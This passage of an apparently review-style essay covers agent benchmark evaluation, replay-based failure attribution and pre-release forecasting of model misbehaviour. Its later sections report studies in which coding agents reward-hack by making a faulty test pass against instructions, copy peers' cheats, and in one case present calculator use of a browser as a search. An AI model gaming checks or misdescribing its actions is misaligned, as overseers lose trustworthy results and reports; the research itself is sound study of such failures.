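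Outside coding, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, they analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. They gave the models diagnostic questions and measured their abilities using *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of respondents together. They used those abilities to predict success on the agents' tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

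In this study the models differed a lot and the harnesses only a little. GPT-4o was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the third model was GPT-OSS-120B. Both harnesses were simple loops that let the model call tools. Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated a separate ability for each model in each domain, so the 41.4% may include some differences between domains. They conclude that better harnesses alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. That may be true, but comparing two simple harnesses is a weak test of it.

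The results are therefore compatible. A harness with no retries or checks can lower a good model's score by 10 points, and putting a much weaker model in a good harness can lower the score by 20 or more. There is no general answer to which matters more, because the variance each explains depends on which alternatives the evaluator includes. A developer would learn more from the expected gain of a specific change, such as switching models in the harness already in use.

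### What a common harness can show

The most common remedy is to run every model in the same harness. This supports a claim about the model's contribution, such as that replacing model A with model B in SWE-agent raises the score by 5 points on these tasks. The programmer Simon Willison notes that using the same system prompt for every model is important for a fair comparison, but that such a test doesn't measure how good different harnesses are.

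A common harness isolates the model's contribution only if every model actually runs in it under the same limits. Scale Labs states in footnotes that some models ran in mini-swe-agent instead of SWE-agent, and that some had a limit of 50 turns instead of 250. When two models had different limits, the difference between their scores partly reflects how long each agent was allowed to work.

Results in a common harness also don't show a model's best performance. Princeton HAL's leaderboard for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, had used a harness called CORE-Agent. An outside researcher then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, and it scored so much higher that the organisers declared the benchmark solved. Correcting some grading errors also raised the score. An evaluator who wants to know whether any agent built on a model could do a task should therefore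 treat a score from one harness as a lower limit.

Letting each developer choose its own harness comes closer to showing this limit, but different amounts of tuning may then explain the gaps. For this reason, Morph seems wrong to treat developers' self-reported scores as comparable. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of answering questions about codebases, avoids some of the problem by listing results from both a common harness and the developers' own. GPT-5.4 scores 36.3 in mini-swe-agent and 40.8 in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 30 in mini-swe-agent and 33.3 in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 leads in both comparisons, so its advantage doesn't depend on which kind of harness is used.

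### Full grids and separate ability scores

A full grid supports the broader claim that one model is better than another on average over the tested harnesses, and it can show whether their ranking changes between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses, but their grid shows that the number of tasks matters as much as the number of combinations. If two models disagree on 16% of tasks, detecting a true gap of 2 points at two standard errors would take about 1,600 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 500, so it may not be able to rank models this close.

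A statistical model can fill in a partly empty grid by giving each model and each harness its own ability score. A simple version is

log-odds of success = model ability + harness ability − task difficulty.

This lets an evaluator compare two models that never ran in the same harness, provided that other results connect them. But the formula has no interaction term, so it ranks the models in the same order in every harness, and its estimates can be far off. In CAIS's results, Codex adds 4.2 points for the full model. If nobody had run GPT-5.4 nano in Codex, an additive estimate would have put it at about 42%. Its actual score was 52.1%. Separate ability scores can be a reasonable summary where interactions are small, but checking that they are small requires at least some complete two-by-two comparisons of models and harnesses.

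### Removing decisions from the harness

Sometimes the harness handles so much of the task that the score contains almost no information about the model. In ComtradeBench, agents collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to both the harness and the scoring program. The harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. The scoring program checked the form of the answer instead of comparing it with the correct records, and it gave a set of invented records the same score as the correct set.

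The researchers then gave those decisions to the model and scored the submitted records against the correct ones. The F1 scores of eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a comparison of seven models, changing only the scoring left them all tied, because the harness still made the decisions. Changing only the harness was not enough either, because the old scoring couldn't properly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

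They conclude from this that a score can support a claim about a model's ability to make certain decisions only if the harness leaves those decisions to the model. The decisions must also vary. In an intermediate version of the test, the model's only decision was whether to retry or skip a failed request. It never skipped one in 120 episodes, so the test couldn't show whether that choice mattered. Running a script in place of the model is a simple first check for any agent benchmark.

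Testing a model in a minimal harness gives evidence of what it can do without help, and may reveal differences that a better harness would mask. It doesn't predict how much those differences matter in a product. GPT-5.4 nano looks far weaker than the full model in Terminus-2, but a company that uses Codex would lose only 2.6 points by choosing nano. A minimal harness can also add difficulties. In ComtradeBench, the weakest models had to write out the whole cleaned data set themselves, so their scores of zero may partly reflect trouble with copying rather than poor decisions about faults.

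### Does only the whole agent have a performance?

A model can't edit files or run tests without a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as a reason to attribute performance only to the complete agent for products in use, but not for comparisons between models.

The objection is right that no single number measures a model's contribution in every harness. Where the model and harness interact strongly, as with the small GPT-5.4 models, the contribution depends on the harness, and better statistics can't reduce it to one number. But the difference between two agents that share a harness is well defined, and so is a model's response to a given context. To compare responses, an evaluator can record the context that a harness built at one step and give exactly the same text to several models.

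Reliability over long tasks depends on the model as well as the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe it as a property of the harness, because the harness controls the feedback and the model only responds to it. But feedback helps only if the model uses it well, and models differ in how they respond to errors in their context. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, with the same kind of feedback, yet their scores differed by up to 13 points.

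The right comparison depends on the decision. A company with an established harness should compare models inside it, even if a different model would win in another harness. A company that plans to build a harness around whichever model it buys should test each model in the best harness it can build for that model, spending equal effort on each.

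## Failed agent runs: rerunning from a saved point to find the responsible step

A developer can't tell from benchmark scores what went wrong in a particular run. To find out, people usually read the transcript, or have a language model read it, and name the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, a kind of decomposition that usually assigns all the blame to one step. Rerunning the agent from a saved point can provide much better evidence if the restored run behaves like the original.

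### Blame assigned by reading

The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests how well language models identify the agent and step responsible for a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones, according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). People marked the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was about 54% for the agent and 14% for the step. Finding the step is harder partly because a run has many more steps than agents.

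The annotators didn't correct the steps and rerun the systems, so their labels are also judgements. *Who&When Pro* (2026) gets firmer labels by inserting the errors itself. Its developers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. This left 12,326 runs.

Newer models find many of these planted errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on 311 runs, each 30 steps long, from an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the runs come from a different kind of system and each contains exactly one planted error.

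Planting an error can also leave traces that reveal where it is. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step without access to the task or the other steps, and it found the error in all 311 runs. The agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, because of how the benchmark resumes a run after inserting an error. Small models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, so they had not relied much on where the reasoning stopped.

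The same researchers compared planted errors with natural failures on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both.

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie only because of the benchmark's mix of failures. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for diagnosing natural failures, although the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of planting a failure from the effect of task type, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other kinds of task.

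A step's position can predict whether it is labeled as the cause of a failure as well as its wording can. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Many agents had failed by stopping too early, and the labels put the decisive step at the end by convention. The researchers also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found only 66 with an action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped, so no single action had made the task impossible.

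*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations. On this view, scores on earlier benchmarks are low largely because of how the benchmarks were built. That seems at least partly right, but accepting several answers would not show that any of them caused the failure.

### Why a transcript cannot identify a cause

Suppose an agent skipped its tests in 80% of its failed runs. Skipping them may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may have used up the agent's time, so that it both skipped the tests and submitted a bad fix. In the second case, running the tests would have revealed the bad fix, but the agent would still have had no time to repair it. The agent might also have skipped its tests just as often in its successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a study of 150 runs in which failures to verify were common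 even in successful runs.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones can rule out the last explanation, but it can't separate skipped tests from hard tasks unless the records include each task's difficulty. Component C had the same problem, because its errors followed one another for reasons unrelated to its history.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a related problem when they studied how attackers' instructions reach an agent. In a large set of recorded attacks, 84.9% of those that led to unsafe actions arrived in responses from online services, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and the risky behaviour involved, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether the route matters.

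### Redrawing a step

Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software that does this for language-model agents. To test step k, an experimenter

1. restores the environment and the history to their state just before step k,
2. has the same model choose step k again, or replaces the step with a chosen action,
3. lets the agent continue to the end, choosing every later step afresh, and
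4. repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original failure.

*Redrawing* step k means choosing it again with nothing changed except chance. If the agent still fails every time, either the failure was already settled before step k or the choice at step k had no effect on it. Shah's software can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to a different model from step k onwards.

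Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund it should have refused, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Assume it makes the wrong decision half the time and the other steps always go as planned.

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 50% |
| 2. Decide whether to refund | 50% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% |

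The agent made its decision before the money left the account in step 3, though someone reading the transcript might blame that step. A rerun from step 1 also redraws step 2, so step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2, even though looking up the order had no influence on the decision. Every step before the real cause will show an effect for the same reason.

Shah solves this by naming the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, this is step 2. The rule also found the right step in a simulated three-step run where Shah had made the middle step decisive.

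The rule finds the last point at which a different choice could have saved the run, which may not be where the error began. If step 3 included a check that catches 30% of wrong refunds, redrawing that step would prevent 30% of the failures, and the rule would identify the failed check instead of the bad decision. The result also depends on the number of reruns, because more reruns can detect a smaller effect at a later step. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone for a rerun, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

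### Repairs and chance recoveries

Developers often want to know which change would have prevented the failure. Replacing a step with a better action and rerunning the agent can answer this, but an agent may also succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, account for this with a placebo. They had 13 models examine 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. Each model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times. For the placebo, the agent continued five times from the same point after repeating its original action. The score is

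repair effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The best model, Grok 4.7, had a repair effect of 51.3 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo lowered the models' scores by 2 to 12 points. This subtraction would matter more for carelessly chosen steps, because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when restarted at random steps with its original action.

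The phrase "the responsible step" can be misleading, because a failed run can sometimes be repaired at more than one step. One run of 44 steps failed because the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one of five after the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes instead of none. Changing a refund at step 42 led to no successes, compared with three after the original action.

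As with emergency braking in the simulated crashes, a successful repair doesn't show that the replaced action was the original mistake. But knowing what would have helped is often enough for a developer, and agreement with a label is a poor substitute for that knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by repair effect, but it would have ranked first if Canale and Soulis had used the step most often chosen by the other models as the correct answer. These ranks are weak evidence, though, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

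The results apply to failures that recur. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. When they tried to collect such failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three candidates, and the agent recovered from each in at least 60% of reruns. Failures that an agent often recovers from when rerun may have no single step that needs fixing.

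Without a placebo replacement for comparison, a step can be wrongly blamed for a failure when the agent recovers by chance in a rerun. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) holds a step responsible if any of three replacements for it turns the failure into a success. If an agent recovers by chance in 20% of reruns, at least one of three reruns will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), even when the replacements do nothing. The paper reports repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failures, but 64% of those repairs came from three of its four benchmarks, where it used predicted outcomes instead of real reruns.

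### When a failure needs two errors

Redrawing one step at a time gives confusing results when two errors cause a failure together. Shah tested this with a simulated three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong; the third step has no effect. The total effect Shah reports implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. The chance that a rerun fails depends on which of the two recorded errors are kept.

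| Errors kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| First only | 30% |
| Second only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Redrawing either step while the other error stays in place lowers the chance of failure by 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, although both errors together raise the chance of failure by only 91. If the other step is redrawn as well, each error accounts for just 21 points. If a redrawn step always went right, the 70 and 21 points would become 100 and 0, so a single-step test would give each error all the blame or none, depending on whether the other error stays in place. The rule of blaming the latest step that matters would identify only the second error.

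The Shapley value averages a step's contribution over every order in which the recorded errors could be put back. The first error adds 21 points if it comes back before the second and 70 if it comes back after it, so its share is

(0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455.

The second error gets the same share, the third step gets zero, and the total is 0.91. Shah estimated the shares from a random sample of orders and got 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909. Longer runs require sampling because the number of combinations doubles with each step, and the runs in Canale and Soulis's study averaged 66 steps.

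Equal shares don't show whether fixing one error would prevent the failure. If redrawn steps always go right, two errors each get a share of 0.5 whether both were necessary for the failure or either alone was enough. Fixing one error would prevent the failure only if both were necessary. The table of combinations distinguishes the two cases, so an evaluator should report it along with the shares when only a few steps are involved.

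Computing Shapley values can also require unrealistic runs. Keeping a late action while resampling the earlier ones may produce a run in which the agent refunds an order it never looked up. Shah's simulation is designed to avoid this problem, and the published tests don't include a real agent whose causes of failure were already known.

### Four ways to change the history

Sometimes the suspected cause is something the agent read rather than a step it took. The experimenter can then use controlled probing, which means restoring a saved point and changing only the agent's history before letting it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change.

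| Change | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects the errors or substitutes an error-free history |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the text but attributes it to another source, such as a user or a tool |
| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless or idealised text of the same length |
| Injection | Inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary |

The running-total experiment used histories with corrected errors and histories with inserted errors. Another experiment, a provenance swap, moved a model's wrong claims into messages from other sources.

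A placebo history, in which invented records replace real ones, can separate the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which language models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. One model cooperated 6.9% of the time with its real history, but 97.4% of the time when the researchers replaced 78 of its 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation. Both histories had the same number of rounds, so length alone can't explain the lack of cooperation.

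All four changes leave the environment as it was, so they measure the effect of what the agent reads, given the current files and records. If an earlier error also damaged the files, as in the chains of related bugs, the experimenter has to restart the run from a point before the error to measure its full effect.

### Checking the replay

A rerun is useful only if the restored state is accurate. One check is to restore the same snapshot several times and see whether the copies behave alike, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that this can fail badly. They took snapshots at 24 points in an environment whose tools fail at random, and used a fixed script in place of a language model so that the agent's choices could not add variation.

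| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies differ from one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy differs from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy differs after the random stream is also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The environment decided which tool calls would fail by drawing numbers from a random sequence fixed by an initial seed. The live run had used some of those numbers by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how many, so every restored copy started from the beginning of the sequence. The copies agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong position. Saving the position in the sequence fixed the problem, as did rebuilding the state by replaying all the earlier actions with the same seed.

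The final grade never changed in these tests, because the script retried each failed call. An evaluator who compared only final grades would have missed the error. A real agent might change its plan after a failed call, but the experiment didn't measure this.

To estimate how often an agent fails after a change, a study needs reruns in which random events, such as tool failures, occur at the right rates, but the reruns don't have to copy the live run exactly. Each rerun must use different random numbers, because five reruns that share a seed provide only one sample of tool failures, however closely their results agree.

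Language models also add randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Evaluators of hosted models will usually have to compare failure rates over many reruns. Canale and Soulis did this to account for variation in the agent's choices, but they made their environment fully predictable. Before each intervention, they checked that repeating the recorded actions produced identical results.

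### Letting a new model answer recorded conversations

Developers can apply the same idea to records of ordinary use, in what they call production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. They sample conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the notation of the earlier formula, the forecast is

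F = Σ d_old(x) · π_new(y | x) · s(x, y),

where s is 1 if the reply misbehaves and 0 otherwise. The responses come from the new model, but the old model helped to produce the histories.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer than assuming the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but they weren't better on average. They were more useful where behaviour had changed, and were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

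The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts failed, they later had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The remaining error came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own histories with its replies to GPT-5.2's histories. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

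This is good evidence that borrowed histories work fairly well for two similar models. The approximation could be much worse for a model that reacts strongly to its own mistakes. Suppose the old model erred on 5% of turns, and the new one behaves like component A, which errs 10% of the time after a correct turn and 50% after an error. The forecast would be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%. Once the new model produced its own histories, its error rate would rise to 16.7%. The forecast would be right for component B, which errs 16.7% of the time whatever came before. The test would therefore favour A, although the two have the same error rate in use.

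Sampling one new reply also shows little about how errors are spread across conversations. If 0.1% of replies misbehave and every conversation has ten replies, the misbehaviour could occur once in each of 1% of conversations, or in every reply of 0.1% of conversations. A sample of single replies would give the same rate in both cases. It can't show whether a user would notice a bad answer and correct it, or follow it and make things worse.

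Continuing the conversation would require a simulated user, whose behaviour would affect the result. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting rates per turn, for which later turns matter less.

A single turn by a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI used 120,000 internal runs by GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, and had another language model simulate the tool calls. When this simulator had access to the original run, the code repository and a database of earlier tool responses, a model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance. But the simulator can copy recorded responses only while the new agent acts much like the old one, so it is probably least reliable when their actions differ.

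## Cheating: an agent alone and an agent among others

To test whether a model cheats, evaluators usually give it a task to do alone. The test is meant to reveal the model's disposition, or what it would do in given circumstances. In the earlier notation, a disposition is part of the rule π(y | x), and a solo test samples that rule only for inputs x that contain no other agent's work. In a team that shares its work, each agent's output becomes part of the others' inputs. If a model that behaved well alone cheats in a team, the cause could be the model or the group.

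Most of the evidence concerns *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's scoring rules while defeating the task's purpose. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Pan and colleagues showing that feedback loops can induce reward hacking without any change to a model's weights. *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still often give in to faulty tests that reject their correct code. Both results concern single agents.

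### One faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

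Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Teammates had little to do with this increase. One sentence in the team instructions said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

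Teammates' cheating had a further effect once it appeared in the record. The table separates comparisons where Vaid chose what each agent saw from those where the other agents' behaviour determined it.

| Comparison | Cheated in the first case | Cheated in the second case | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live teams: only honest work in view, or an accepted cheat | 4% | 94% | observed |
| Prepared records: no accepted cheat, or one | 44% | 96% | assigned |
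| Prepared records: acceptance later reversed, or left standing | 68% | 96% | assigned |
| New problem, after an empty record or an accepted cheat | 32% | 70% | assigned |
| Networks: no cheating neighbour, or at least one | 2% | 44% | observed |

The effect is probably smaller than the live teams suggest. If some problems tempt agents more than others, teams working on those problems will contain both more cheats to see and more agents who would have cheated anyway. The 4% figure is further evidence of this. At a uniform cheating rate of 33%, an agent in a team of 16 would have 15 honest teammates only 0.2% of the time (0.67 to the 15th power), so the agents who saw only honest work probably came mostly from small teams and less tempting problems. With prepared records, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points instead of 90, still a very large effect.

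The same selection problem arises outside the laboratory. In a recent incident, cheating seemed to spread through a message board that AI agents shared. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

Models also differ greatly. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points, to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 41 points, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

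*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found much smaller effects in a randomised experiment. Each of its 420 teams, drawn from seven models, included a scripted teammate. The other agents cheated in 66.2% of cases when this teammate admitted to cheating, 62.9% when it stayed silent, and 55.7% when it said that it had reported the faulty test. These averages include models that either cheated or didn't, whatever the teammate did. The exposure to cheating was also weaker than Vaid's. Every agent had a different task, so the teammate's message described a cheat without supplying code the others could use, and nothing marked the cheat as accepted.

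### Rejected cheats and new problems

Many agents cheated even after seeing that a cheat had been rejected. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated too. That 34% is hard to interpret without a matching control group, since between 6% and 44% of agents cheated with no cheat in view, depending on the instructions. But an agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

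Warnings worked well only if they came early. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted in the record.

The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the carry-over depended mostly on the conversation history. Many of the exposed agents had presumably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been responding to their own past conduct as well as a teammate's.

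### From a low solo rate to a high group rate

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

If 30% of agents have a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is

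0.3 × 44% + 0.7 × 2% = 14.6%.

A group rate of about 15% is therefore compatible with a rate of 2% in isolation. Nor would it stay at 15%, because more cheating gives more agents a cheating neighbour. Suppose that a share c of agents cheated in the last round and that they are scattered at random. The share of agents with at least one cheater among six neighbours is

e = 1 − (1 − c)⁶,

and the next round's cheating rate is 0.44e + 0.02(1 − e). The table compares a model that responds this way with one that ignores its neighbours.

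| Round | Agents with a cheating neighbour | Responsive model cheats | Unresponsive model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 66% | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 39% | 2% |

Both models cheat 2% of the time when tested alone. Repeating the solo test a million times would not distinguish them, because e is always zero in that test, so the 44% never affects the result.

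This calculation treats the 44% and the 2% as effects of exposure, but Vaid only observed which agents had a cheating neighbour. In networks whose honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater had six neighbours among 191 live agents, so direct copying can explain at most about 3 of the 11 percentage points in that first round. Other agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. Warnings lowered the final rate to 12%, from 30% without them, and this evidence is firmer because Vaid assigned the warnings.

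Hu and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to spread. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from others, sampled at random. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of passing submissions by roughly

R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 on an easy task with u = 0.8, so cheating dies out. On a hard task with u = 0.3, R is 1.67 and cheating grows. The model's tendency to copy a cheat is the same in both cases, but the hard task has fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

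### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also behave worse than a single agent even when no agent copies a bad example. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model. Across 12 business tasks, the teams served the client's goals better but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely.

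Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) looked for the cause. They had either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight coders) build a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was only about 1 point lower. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

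The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to handle. For each run they recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed harm, and whether any tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than groups on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

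The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, as they acknowledge. A team that was more cautious from the start might both test more and treat more patients. The researchers also used a language model to label the behaviours and gave it each run's safety result, which may have made it more likely to find testing and repairs in the safer runs.

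Changes to the team give better evidence because they were assigned. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

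The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. In the document, the manager set out safety requirements for everyone. The document did not lead teams to test more or notice more harm, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems.

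In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found similar passivity among agents that each served a different user. In one of the four settings, agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for one agent serving everyone. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Adding a leader helped here too. However, the single agent also saw every user's request, so the gap between it and the teams reflects divided information and competing goals as well as diffused responsibility.

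### Whether susceptibility belongs to the model or the group

On one reading, susceptibility to peers is a property of the model. The weights stay fixed throughout these experiments, and an agent knows its teammates only through what it reads, so its response to a given record is part of π. Evaluators can measure that response with controlled probes. When Vaid showed agents a prepared record with one accepted cheat, 96% cheated, close to the 94% in live teams. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested agents without a group. They told purchasing agents that another company had been fined for breaking an environmental rule. Compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast, while GLM 4.7 Flash's 11-point rise was not significant.

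The other reading is that cheating belongs to the group, since identical agents can end up behaving in opposite ways. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with pairs of opposing opinions. They found that an agent chooses the first opinion with probability

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where m runs from −1 (everyone else holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone else holds the first), β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. According to the formula, a large group that starts evenly split settles at about 99% support for the first opinion, but one that starts below 40% settles at about 3%. A test of one agent facing an even split would give no hint of the second outcome.

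How agents are grouped can also matter. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared eight jobs and each agent's prompt contained a number. Two arrangements used the same set of prompts, but the members of a group all had the same number in one and different numbers in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol agents requested one of the options almost equally often in both arrangements (158 and 160 times out of 216), yet groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members had the same number and 7.25 when they had different numbers.

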